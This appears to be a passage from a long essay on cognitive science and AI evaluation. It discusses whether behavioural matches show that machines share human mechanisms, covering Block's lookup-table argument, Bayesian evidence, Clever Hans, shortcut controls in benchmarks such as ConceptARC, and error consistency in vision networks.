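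The machine would give a sensible reply to anything the judge might type. But Block holds that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. The man copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other, and so seems to play brilliantly against both.

Block used the machine to attack a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. If the machine has that capacity and is not intelligent, the definition is wrong. He concluded only that some kinds of processing, such as looking up every reply, rule intelligence out, not that an intelligent being must work as humans do. In the same paper he imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds process information quite differently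 from ours. He says that denying their intelligence would be "crude human chauvinism".

Nobody could build the machine, as Block's own rough calculation shows. Suppose there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful 20-word sentences and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. That gives (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block also describes a smaller version that stores a single reply to each remark. Only the judge's 50 sentences can then vary, but that still leaves about 10<sup>750</sup> branches.

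Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. This is a fair answer to someone who defends the definition, but it has much less force when the question is how a real machine converses. No real machine contains a table of replies to every possible conversation, so one that replies sensibly for an hour, whatever the judge types, must produce its replies in another way. Even a language model with 685 billion weights has far too few to store that many replies. Good performance therefore rules out some mechanisms but leaves many others possible. Block suggests, for example, that a smaller store of conversations might be enough to meet an ordinary human standard if the programmers added tricks like those of ELIZA, a 1960s program that picked out key words and turned them into questions.

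Not everybody accepts that the table would be unintelligent. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) argues that it could be built without programmers writing its answers. If scientists had a working computational model of a human mind, an automatic procedure could replace all its calculations with stored results, much as programmers speed up software by saving answers it will need again. McDermott thinks that anyone who credits the original model with mental states should also credit the table. He adds that the table would have to store pauses along with the words, because Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and a judge would notice if the machine did not.

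Even if McDermott is right about intelligence, the table and the model it came from produce their replies by different steps. They would give the same answers at the same speed, so no one could tell them apart from an hour of conversation.

### How much evidence a match gives

A match can be evidence for a shared mechanism without proving it. A rash typical of measles does not prove that a patient has measles, but it gives a doctor reason to test for it. Guest and Martin warn that restating a claim in terms of probability does not make the claim sound. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability using new evidence, does at least use the implication in the direction they defend, from a shared mechanism to matching results. Using it requires estimating how likely a match would be if the machine shared the human mechanism, and also how likely a match would be if it did not,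 which people tend to leave out.

The following numbers are made up for illustration. Suppose a researcher gives a 30 per cent chance that a machine shares the human mechanism and a 70 per cent chance that it uses a shortcut. A machine with the shared mechanism would pass the task 95 per cent of the time and a machine with the shortcut 90 per cent of the time. If the machine passes,

*P*(shared | pass) = (0.95 × 0.30) / (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.70) = 0.285 / 0.915 ≈ 0.31

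The probability that the machine has the shared mechanism has risen from 30 to 31 per cent. Suppose the researcher had instead used a control test that a machine with the shared mechanism passes 90 per cent of the time and a machine with the shortcut passes 10 per cent of the time. A pass would then raise the probability from 30 per cent to 0.27 / 0.34, or about 79 per cent.

| Test | Passes if the mechanism is shared | Passes if it is a shortcut | 30% becomes, after a pass | 30% becomes, after a failure |
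|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 95% | 90% | 31% | 18% |
| Control test | 90% | 10% | 79% | 5% |

The ratio between the two pass rates matters far more here than the machine's score on the original task. That ratio is about 1.06 for the original task and 9 for the control test, so the machine would have to pass 41 independent tasks like the original to provide as much evidence as one pass on the control test. Such tasks are seldom independent, because a shortcut that works on one will probably work on others of the same type. A long list of high scores may therefore be weaker evidence than it looks.

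The example omits the possibility that a machine may use neither a shortcut nor the human mechanism. Suppose the researcher gives a 30 per cent chance to the human mechanism, 30 per cent to a different mechanism that also has the full capacity, and 40 per cent to a shortcut. Either mechanism with the full capacity would pass the control test 90 per cent of the time. After a pass, the probability of a shortcut falls to about 7 per cent, and the probability of each of the other two rises to about 47 per cent. The researcher now has good evidence that the machine has the capacity, but is no closer to knowing which of the two mechanisms it uses. To settle that question, the researcher has to combine the control test with other evidence, such as timing.

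### Can behaviour be no evidence at all?

Some critics of AI go further than saying that behaviour is weak evidence. Because people readily see minds in machines, as they did with ELIZA, these critics treat a machine's behaviour as no evidence of an ability unless there is a theoretical reason to think the machine could have it. For language, the reason might be that the machine's words have *grounding*, a connection to the things they refer to. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, finds this rule in arguments by Bender and Koller and by Gary Marcus, and shows that it has a strange consequence.

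Suppose that passing a language test makes it more likely that a machine understands language, both when its words are grounded and when they are not. Under the rule, passing must still leave the overall probability of understanding unchanged. Both can be true only if passing makes grounding less likely. As an invented example, suppose a grounded machine has an 80 per cent chance of understanding if it passes and 60 per cent if it fails, while an ungrounded one has 20 and 10 per cent. If a quarter of the machines that pass are grounded, the overall chance after a pass is 35 per cent. For the chance after a failure to be the same, half of the machines that fail must be grounded, so failure would be a sign of grounding. As Rushing remarks, a rubbish bin that does not answer our questions would become a better candidate for grounding, and a student who does answer would become a worse one.

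This is a good argument against giving behaviour no weight at all. Rushing also attacks the milder rule that behaviour provides very little evidence without a theoretical reason. He argues that this rule either leads to nearly the same absurdity or requires sophisticated behaviour to be very common in the world. The second option is less troubling than he suggests. In the example above, a pass on the original task provides very little evidence because the machine had a 91.5 per cent chance of passing anyway. That figure applies to a machine trained for the task, so it does not imply that most objects in the world can do it. Rushing himself recommends asking how each plausible causal model would produce the behaviour and weighing the models accordingly, which can justify giving a particular success very little weight.

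### Do hard tasks leave only one solution?

Supporters of comparisons between networks and brains can challenge the 90 per cent in the first row of the table. They can argue that a hard task may have so few solutions that a machine which succeeds is unlikely to work very differently from a person. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, call this idea the *contravariance principle*. Under this principle, harder tasks have fewer solutions for networks of a given size, and those solutions should be more alike.

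The corn maze fits this idea, because wall-following no longer works if the task is to take the shortest route from any starting point, even after somebody has blocked a path. But a wide range of problems is not always enough. Cummins's two multiplying machines both get every product right, so no multiplication problem can separate them by their answers. A time limit would, because the machine that adds repeatedly needs millions of steps when the multiplier has seven digits. So the argument from hard tasks depends on limits of time and memory as well as on the variety of the problems. Even with such limits, an expert with an abacus and an expert with a pencil may both finish in time.

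Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned the principle into mathematics. They compare two networks, A and B, that receive the same inputs. The networks are *weakly aligned* at a layer if fixed weighted sums of the values in A, plus constants, give the values in B:

*z<sup>B</sup>*(*x*) = *T z<sup>A</sup>*(*x*) + *a* for every input *x*

Here *z<sup>A</sup>*(*x*) and *z<sup>B</sup>*(*x*) are the lists of values in the two layers before each unit applies its fixed function, *T* is a table of weights and *a* is a list of constants. The networks are *strongly aligned* if each unit in A has its own counterpart in B that differs at most in scale. Yamins and Nayebi prove that on a hard enough task, weak alignment at two neighbouring layers guarantees strong alignment at the earlier one, even though strong alignment seems a much stricter condition.

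The reason is easiest to see with units that replace negative sums with zero, which puts a bend in their response at zero. If the next layer uses such a unit, the bend affects the values there, and no weighted sum can remove it. Two networks that are weakly aligned before and after this step must therefore have their bends in the same places, so their units match. If a layer of A has *d* units, and any network of that design needs at least *m* units there to do the task well enough, then at least *m*/*d* of A's units have a counterpart in B. For example, if a task needs at least 80 units in a layer of 100, at least 80 per cent of them match. Yamins and Nayebi use *m* to measure how hard the task is.

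Yamins and Nayebi also prove that if two networks are weakly aligned at the last layer and have no redundant units, they are strongly aligned at the earlier layers too, with rare exceptions. They conclude that similarities between brains and artificial networks are probably inevitable when both are minimal solutions to hard tasks.

The proofs assume that two networks' last layers agree on every input, which is a stronger condition than equal scores. Two image classifiers can each be right nine times out of ten but make their mistakes on different pictures, and then they don't meet this condition. A second version of the theorem allows small disagreements, but its guarantee weakens as they grow. Yamins and Nayebi leave to future work whether brains and trained networks are minimal, and whether learning tends to steer them towards the rare exceptions. The theorem is about layered networks of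 simple units, so it applies to people only if the brain is, at some useful level of description, a network of that kind.

Experiments give the idea some support. Researchers typically compare a network with a brain by using a small amount of brain data to fit weighted sums of the network's units to the recorded responses. Yamins and Nayebi point out that networks that do better at their tasks also tend to predict brain responses better. In vision, early layers best match the brain areas that process an image first, and later layers match later areas. But untrained networks with random weights also often predict brain responses better than chance, though usually less well than trained ones. Some of the match therefore comes from the network's design or the images rather than from learning the task.

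Networks also resemble each other. Yamins and Nayebi reproduce a 2025 result by Thobani and colleagues, who compared networks of one design that were trained to sort the same images but started from different random weights. The networks were close to weakly aligned just before each layer applied its fixed function, and much less so just afterwards. This is expected if the networks make use of that function's nonlinearity, but this is an easy case because they shared a design and training images.

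In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued that as networks become more capable, their representations of the world converge, even if one network learns from images and another from text. They tested whether two networks place the same items close together. Better language models overlapped more with a vision model, but the score reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The trend supports the hypothesis, but a score that low still allows for many differences between the networks.

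Networks may converge because the world has a structure that any capable system must pick up, in which case people may well have converged on it too. But networks could also converge because engineers build them from similar units and train them by similar methods on photographs and text that people chose to produce. We therefore need data from people to show that they share the same representation. Even then, a shared mechanism would also require the same steps for using that representation. Two walkers with identical maps of the corn maze can find the same shortest route even if one searches forwards from the entrance and the other backwards from the exit.

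## How do researchers check whether a high score came from a shortcut?

A *shortcut* is a strategy that earns a high score on a task without the capacity the task is meant to test. The best-known example is Clever Hans, a horse that became famous in Germany in 1904 for answering sums by tapping a hoof. He could also read a clock, recognise playing cards and identify the composer of a piece of music. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells his story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her lecture at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. Observers at first suspected a hoax, but Hans could perform even when his trainer was away, and an official study that year declared his abilities genuine.

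By 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had worked out how the horse Hans answered questions. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, and also when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Pfungst concluded that Hans was using small changes in the questioner's expression to know when to stop tapping, and could not count or calculate. The questioners made these changes unintentionally. Even when Pfungst tried to suppress his own, Hans could still read them.

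A horse that can add and a horse that reads faces will both stop tapping at the right number if the questioner knows the answer and is in plain view, so more sums of the same kind could not have shown whether the horse was adding or reading faces. Asking a question whose answer the questioner doesn't know separates the two, because a horse that can add doesn't need anyone else to know the total. Sending the trainer away was also a control experiment, but it ruled out only signals from the trainer.

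### Infants and the bouncing climber

Pfungst's controls settled the question about Hans, but disputes over rival explanations can last much longer. In 2007, J. K. Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants as young as six months prefer individuals who help others. The infants watched a puppet show in which a wooden circle with googly eyes tried to climb a hill and kept sliding back. In one episode a triangle, also with googly eyes, pushed it to the top, and in another a similar square pushed it to the bottom. When the infants were then allowed to reach for one of the two, almost all of them chose the helper. The researchers also tested for simpler preferences, such as liking upward movement more than downward, and the infants showed no clear preference in those controls.

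In 2012, a group led by Damian Scarf noticed that the circle bounced after the helper pushed it to the top of the hill but not after the hinderer pushed it down. The infants may have chosen the helper just because they liked the bouncing. To test this, the group showed the circle bouncing only at the top after the helper's push, only at the bottom after the hinderer's push, or in both places. The infants' choices followed the bouncing, and when the circle bounced in both episodes they split evenly. The second version best separates the two explanations, because a preference for helpers predicts that infants will choose the helper, while a preference for bouncing predicts that they will choose the hinderer.

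Hamlin responded in 2015 with new experiments suggesting that small differences in Scarf's puppet shows might have kept infants from seeing that the circle was trying to get up the hill. Infants who didn't see that goal couldn't see the helping either, and might have chosen by the bouncing because they had nothing else to go on. In 2024, researchers at 37 laboratories published a much larger replication and found no significant difference between choices of the helper and the hinderer. This is strong evidence against the original claim that infants prefer the helper. It doesn't show that they can't tell helping from hindering, since an infant might notice the difference and still reach for either puppet.

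### Six principles for testing machines

Mitchell thinks that this kind of back-and-forth is common in psychology and too rare in AI, where reviewers tend to dismiss replications as lacking novelty. In her lecture she drew six principles from research on infants and animals:

1. Be aware of your own tendency to see human qualities in animals and machines.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and design control experiments for other strategies that could produce the same behaviour.
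3. Make new variations of the test items to see whether the success carries over.
4. Be curious about the mechanism behind the performance.
5. Distinguish performance from competence.
6. Analyse the failures, and treat negative results as worth having.

A machine can do well on a hard exam written for people but worse on an easier one in the same subject, which we would not expect of a person. *Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026) gives an example. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got every question right on AIME, the American mathematics competition, but scored less than 75 per cent on a contest for third and fourth graders (aged about eight to ten). A year earlier, OpenAI's o1 had scored as high on AIME as the top 0.1 per cent of American high-school students but could not successfully play noughts and crosses.

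People learn easier mathematics first, so a person's high AIME score is good evidence that they can do easier problems too. A model's training need not follow that order. But GPT-5.2's weak score on the children's contest does not prove that it solved the AIME problems by a shortcut. Contests for young children often use pictures, and if this one did, the model may have struggled to interpret them rather than to do the mathematics.

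### Taking the picture away

The second principle has led to a simple test for models that answer questions about images, in which researchers withhold the image. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell described an AI system that seemed very good at reasoning about diagrams in scientific papers. When researchers removed the diagrams, it could still answer the questions, because certain words in them happened to go with the correct answers. Like Hans, the system was using a cue that its testers had not noticed.

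The same control can also rule out a shortcut. *ChemExplain* (2026) is a set of multiple-choice chemistry questions that come with images. Three models took it without the images, and all scored below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing, so the wording can't explain their success with the images. Researchers would need another control to rule out shortcuts that a model could use within the image, such as recognising a familiar molecule and recalling a stock explanation of its behaviour.

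### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

Researchers who withhold the image are testing for one particular cue. Mitchell's third principle helps them test a broader suspicion, that a language model's training text included similar problems and the model is adapting memorized answers. Since 2023, researchers have argued about whether this happens with *letter-string analogies*, puzzles that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed for studying how people make analogies. For example, if abcd changes to abce, what should ijkl change to? Most people answer ijkm.

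Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 outscored the average of 57 university students on most types of these puzzles, and concluded that it had developed an ability to reason by analogy. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, changed the puzzles to make them less like anything in the training data, and tested people on the new versions to check that they were fair.

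Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger test with made-up alphabets. In some, they moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters to new places. In others, they replaced letters with symbols. Suppose e and m swap places. The letter after d is m and the letter after l is e, so if abcd changes to abcm, ijkl should change to ijke. The solver sees the new alphabet above the puzzle, so they don't have to remember it.

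Lewis and Mitchell collected answers from 263 people, who solved 14 puzzles each, and from GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On the simple puzzles, people did well with every alphabet, while the models' scores fell sharply. On harder puzzles, such as those that also reversed the order of the letters or put distracting letters between them, people and models both did poorly even with the normal alphabet. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) gives overall figures from an earlier version of the experiment with 136 people. The people averaged 75.3 per cent, compared with 48.8 for GPT-3, 35.0 for GPT-3.5 and 45.2 for GPT-4.

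The models handled some kinds of change better than others. Lewis and Mitchell also used grids of digits in which the solver has to work out the pattern and fill in one missing entry. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to people or models. Moving the missing entry away from the bottom right corner did not affect people's scores but sharply lowered the models' scores. Training text probably contains many puzzles with the gap in that corner, so this result fits well with the suspicion that the models relied on a shortcut.

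Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, offered a different explanation. They argued that to solve a puzzle in a shuffled alphabet, a model has to find each letter's position in a list, which requires precise counting, and language models were known to count badly. They tested plain GPT-4 and a version that could write and run code. Plain GPT-4 did worse than people, but the version with code did about as well as they did. It used code to look up the letters' positions without being told to. When its answer was right, it usually also explained the rule accurately.

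Lewis and Mitchell had partly anticipated this objection. They asked the models for the letter just before or after a given letter in the made-up alphabet, and the models were generally right. An inability to find the next letter therefore can't fully explain the models' errors, although finding it may be harder in the middle of a longer problem. Webb and colleagues also changed more than the ability to count in their comparison. They told plain GPT-4 to give only the answer, whereas the version with code usually reasoned step by step first, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra reasoning.

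On either explanation, though, GPT-4 could solve these analogies under better conditions. Webb and colleagues are right that remembered answers can't easily explain its success on puzzles with a shuffled alphabet. But they acknowledge that people don't write code to find a letter in a list, so GPT-4's success is evidence of the capacity but not of a human mechanism.

Later results are similarly mixed. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a review, describes an experiment by Musker and colleagues in which Claude 3 matched people on one kind of analogy and GPT-4 did not. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested small models on three-letter strings in the normal alphabet. After two worked examples, the models mostly solved puzzles in which the last letter moves forward by one, but they did worse when the first letter moves back by one. On these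 harder puzzles, Google's Gemma got the changed first letter right only 23.6 per cent of the time and the unchanged last letter right every time. Gemma evidently identified which letter to leave unchanged, but a score for whole answers would have hidden this.

A model's lower score on changed problems is evidence that it differs from people only if people's scores don't drop too. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), researchers changed single words in everyday problems about cause and effect so that a different answer became correct. People and 46 language models made similar mistakes on the changed problems. People who got a problem wrong the first time were much more likely to get it wrong again, so their mistakes were not just lapses of attention. If the researchers had tested only the models, they might have concluded that the models lacked something that people have.

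### Right answers from unintended rules

Researchers can also ask a model for both its answer and its reasoning. Mitchell illustrates the fourth principle with a study by her own group, which concerns a type of puzzle from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), published by François Chollet in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet wanted to measure humanlike general intelligence, based on simple ideas such as objects, numbers, and inside and outside. An early version of OpenAI's o3 got 88 per cent of one ARC test set right when allowed a lot of computation, while people averaged 64 per cent on a somewhat easier set.

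In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles that are built around 16 concepts and simpler than the original ARC puzzles. The models received each puzzle either as an image or as text that gave each colour as a number from 0 to 9. The researchers varied whether the models could run Python code and, for o3, how much it could reason before answering. The human answers came from a 2023 study that recruited people online and showed them only images. Both the models and the people had to produce a grid and state the rule in words, but the 2023 study kept people's rules only when their grids were correct.

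The researchers then sorted the rules by hand. Some expressed the intended idea, some fitted the examples without capturing it, and some did not fit the examples. The table gives results for models that received text and could run code. The last four columns are percentages of the correct grids.

| | Correct grids | Intended rule | Fits the examples, but unintended | Does not fit the examples | Missing or unclear |
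|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| People (images) | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

In one puzzle, the solver sees a row of coloured cells and has to return the middle one. Claude's rule was to find the least common colours, sort them by number and return the second smallest. This fitted all the examples and happened to give the correct grid, but the numbers only label the colours and their order is meant to be irrelevant. In another puzzle, the solver has to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude picked the colour that filled the smallest share of the box around it. Shapes that lie under others tend to have gaps, but the rule would fail if more of the bottom shape were visible.

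Beger and colleagues mainly compare how many of the correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, which was about 7 per cent for people and 27 per cent for o3. When missing and unclear rules are excluded, people stated the intended rule for 91.1 per cent of their correct grids, well ahead of all three models. The size of this gap depends on what the people who gave unclear rules were thinking. If they had all used an unintended or wrong rule, the human total for such rules would be 26.1 per cent, almost the same as o3's 27.2. That is very unlikely, since someone can understand a puzzle but describe it badly. Still, the true gap is probably somewhat smaller than the difference between 91 per cent for people and 73 per cent for o3.

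A larger problem is that people saw colours, while the models received numbers. A person looking at rows of digits might also notice that the answer is always the second smallest. Beger and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say that nobody has tested it. When o3 received images, it gave the intended rule for 70 per cent of its correct grids, about the same as with text. This suggests that the numbers were not the only reason for its unintended rules, though o3 could use code to turn the images back into numbers.

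Beger and colleagues ran a preliminary test of how much the digits in the original ARC puzzles matter by replacing them with symbols such as ! and ?. Over two runs, GPT-5.2 scored 77.2 and 80.8 per cent with digits, and 63.2 and 67.1 per cent with symbols. The model depended on the usual digits to some extent, but it kept more than four fifths of its score without them, so tricks with digits can't explain most of its success.

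The image condition also illustrates the fifth principle, because a score can understate a capacity as well as exaggerate it. With images and code, o3 produced the correct grid for 29.2 per cent of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40 per cent. Gemini got 5.8 per cent of the grids right and 23.5 per cent of the rules. Many of their failures came from misjudging the size of the grid or the position of an object in it.

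### Does a stated rule show which rule the model used?

All of this assumes that the rule a model writes down is related to how it got its answer. Both language models and people can give explanations that don't match what they did, so Beger and colleagues checked whether each grid followed from the rule that came with it. More than 90 per cent did in every setting they examined, and 98 per cent did for o3 with text.

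A model's stated rule is good evidence when the grid is wrong. If the model states an odd rule and produces exactly the wrong grid that rule implies, it was probably not following the intended rule. When the grid is right, the stated rule is much weaker evidence because both rules lead to the same grid, and the claim about shortcuts concerns these correct grids. A better test would be a new puzzle on which the two rules disagree. For Claude's rule about the middle cell, the puzzle could include a row whose middle colour has the highest number. If Claude then returned the colour with the second-smallest number, that would show it had followed the rule it wrote.

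A model also doesn't always give the same rule for a puzzle. Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the puzzles three times, and each model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only 54 to 56 per cent of cases, though the overall proportion in each category hardly changed. o3 can find the intended rule on one attempt and a different rule on another, so a shortcut on one attempt doesn't show that it always solves that puzzle that way. Mitchell calls stated rules only a first approximation to an account of the mechanism.

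### Learning from mistakes

Researchers who follow the sixth principle look at what a system gets wrong. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on puzzles about everyday scenes. In 94 per cent of them, the model misread what the scene showed or missed what it only implied. When several models failed on the same puzzle, they mostly failed for the same reason, which suggests that something in the puzzle is hard for models in general. *ChemExplain* also ran a small experiment on the mechanism, giving models information they might have lacked to see which errors it corrected. Giving them the structural features of the molecule and the relevant chemistry corrected most errors of perception and knowledge, but not most errors in the final step, where a model has to decide which feature explains the result.

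Failures on easy questions attract the most attention. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test from Google, contains 544 easy questions in groups of four, each with one original question and three close variants. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

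The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants, they averaged 85.8 per cent. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 per cent (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The weakest model in Kelly and colleagues' main chart fell to 18.6 per cent, although it nearly always got a question right at least once in several tries.

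The drop from 97 to 86 per cent doesn't by itself show that the models fail to understand the questions, because any system that makes occasional mistakes will do worse when one mistake spoils the whole set. A person who gets 97 per cent of easy questions right, and slips at random on the rest, will get four in a row right about 89 per cent of the time (0.97<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.885). To show that the models are less consistent than people, researchers would have to score people by the same rule. Even the weakest model's results could come from random slips, if it slips often. A model that gets each question right two times in three would get four in a row right about 20 per cent of the time, and at least one of the four right about 99 per cent of the time.

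Kelly and colleagues kept an original question in Humanity's First Exam only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. A model's error rate on the exam is therefore not its error rate on easy questions in general. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another vision test, says researchers should establish what people find easy without looking at where models fail. This seems right for comparing people with machines, but questions that models have already failed are more useful for finding out what goes wrong in machines. In Humanity's First Exam, 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with those than with questions in text. This suggests that the models misread the picture before they start to reason about it.

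### Would a broader set of tests solve the problem?

Google DeepMind has proposed replacing scattered benchmarks with a systematic one. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

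For each faculty, a system would take a range of tasks that its developers have never seen, and an independent party would check the tasks and the results. A large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The resulting profile would give the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty. Burnell and colleagues admit that good tests are still largely missing for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

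This proposal is better than most current practice. A model can't have memorised the answers to unpublished tasks, and a proper human sample would resolve many doubts about comparisons like the one in ConceptARC. The proposal also calls for several formats within each faculty, which matters because Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks sharing a format tend to agree more closely than benchmarks sharing a concept.

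But Clever Hans would have met several of these requirements. Nobody could have taught him the answers to questions that visitors made up on the spot. An outside study confirmed his results. He would also have had an impressive profile, since he did well at arithmetic, clocks, cards and music. This breadth made his abilities more convincing, although he used the same shortcut for all of them. Adding tasks helps only if the shortcut fails on some of them, and a researcher who hasn't thought of the shortcut has no particular reason to include a task where it fails.

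Burnell and colleagues say they want to measure what a system can do, not how it does it. For many purposes that is a sensible choice, and it avoids penalising a machine for working differently from a human. But the names of the faculties imply more than the tasks measure. They point out that if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. They list construct validity among the sources of uncertainty in a profile, and say that researchers have yet to show how each faculty relates to success at real work.

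Adding more tasks could also hide differences between abilities. The ten faculties come from research on people, and abilities that go together in people may not go together in a machine, as GPT-5.2's results in two mathematics contests showed. An average over a dozen reasoning tasks would hide such a difference unless the researchers also published the result for each task. A faculty's score would be more convincing if researchers also ran a version of each task without the most likely cue, for example by using a questioner who doesn't know the answer, and reported both scores in the profile.

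## Does predicting people's choices and errors show that a model works as they do?

An overall score doesn't show which questions a person got wrong, what they answered instead or how long they took. Two pupils who each get 16 out of 20 may have missed the same four questions, which suggests a shared misunderstanding, or they may have no mistakes in common. Researchers who compare machines with people therefore also look at errors on individual items, sequences of choices, reaction times and the steps within a response, such as the order in which a person clicks the squares of a grid. A machine is less likely to match people on all of these by luck than on accuracy alone. But it can still match them without sharing their mechanism, especially if its developers trained it on the same kind of data.

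### Do people and networks fail on the same pictures?

*Error consistency* is how far two systems fail on the same items, beyond the overlap that their accuracies alone would produce. Two people who each get 95 per cent of items right will agree on most of them even if their mistakes are unrelated. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to measure agreement between two raters. If two systems are right on proportions *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> of the items and their mistakes are independent, the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong should be

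*c*<sub>exp</sub> = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)

If the actual share is *c*<sub>obs</sub>, the error consistency is

*κ* = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>)

A value of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means that the two systems always succeed and fail together.

Suppose a person and a network each name 80 of 100 pictures correctly. They should agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of them by chance. If both are right on 75 pictures and both are wrong on 15, they agree on 90 per cent, and *κ* = 0.22 / 0.32 ≈ 0.69. With the same accuracy, they could instead both be right on 65 and both be wrong on 5, which gives 70 per cent agreement and *κ* ≈ 0.06.

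Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In most of the experiments, ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car or dog. Some pictures were ordinary photographs, for which there were data from only two people. Others were line drawings, black silhouettes, or "cue conflict" pictures, which combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another.

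| Pictures | Two people | Two networks | A person and a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 0.33 | 0.62 | Close to 0 |
| Line drawings | 0.32 | 0.48 | Close to 0 |
| Silhouettes | 0.48 | 0.67 | Higher for networks that do better on ImageNet |
| Photographs | 0.37 | 0.45 | Lower for networks that do better on ImageNet |

Random slips can't explain the values close to 0, because they would also have reduced the agreement between two people and between two networks. The networks agreed with each other even when their designs differed, and the highest value, 0.79, was for two networks with 18 and 121 layers. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies. The evidence for this is good, at least for cue conflict pictures and line drawings.

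High error consistency would have been weaker evidence for a shared strategy. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two programs can sort a list by different algorithms and always give the same output. Their measure also records only whether each answer is right or wrong, so it counts as agreement when a person calls a cat a dog and a network calls it a lorry.

One network in the study, CORnet-S, was meant to resemble the brain. It had the top score on Brain-Score, a set of tests that includes how well a network's activity predicts the firing of neurons in monkeys. On cue conflict pictures, however, its error consistency with people was 0.066, compared with 0.068 for ResNet-50, a standard network, and 0.080 for AlexNet, which dates from 2012. The error consistency between CORnet-S and ResNet-50 was 0.711. A network can therefore predict brain activity well and still err on many of the same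 pictures as a standard network.

The gap has since narrowed. In 2021, Geirhos and other researchers tested networks trained on much larger collections of images and found that these networks' errors were more like people's. People still agreed with each other considerably more than with the networks.

### The dispute over models of human vision

*Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers et al., 2023) extended this kind of criticism. Researchers often describe deep networks as the best models of human vision because these networks classify photographs most accurately and best predict people's errors and brain responses. Bowers's group objected that these comparisons don't test which image features produce the good predictions. For example, a photograph that shows a cat's outline normally shows its fur too, so a network that relies on fur can predict the answers of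 a person who relies on outlines. Experiments that vary one feature at a time can show which feature each relies on, and Bowers's group argued that deep networks explain almost none of the findings from such experiments in psychology.

The article appeared with replies from other researchers. Supporters of Brain-Score complained that Bowers's group attacked the leading models without producing a better one, avoided public tests on which rival models can compete, and wanted a separate model for each phenomenon. Tal Golan and colleagues replied that networks are a language for expressing hypotheses about vision, not a single hypothesis, so the failure of one network helps researchers build the next. In their response, Bowers and colleagues agreed that networks will be an important part of future models of vision, but still disagreed about how to judge the similarity between networks and people.

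Both sides can be right about the networks of the time. A model may predict human vision better than every rival and still work quite differently from it, because ranking first only means that the other models predict worse. The disagreement over method also seems smaller given that a public benchmark can include experiments that vary one feature at a time.

### Better at predicting words, worse at predicting readers

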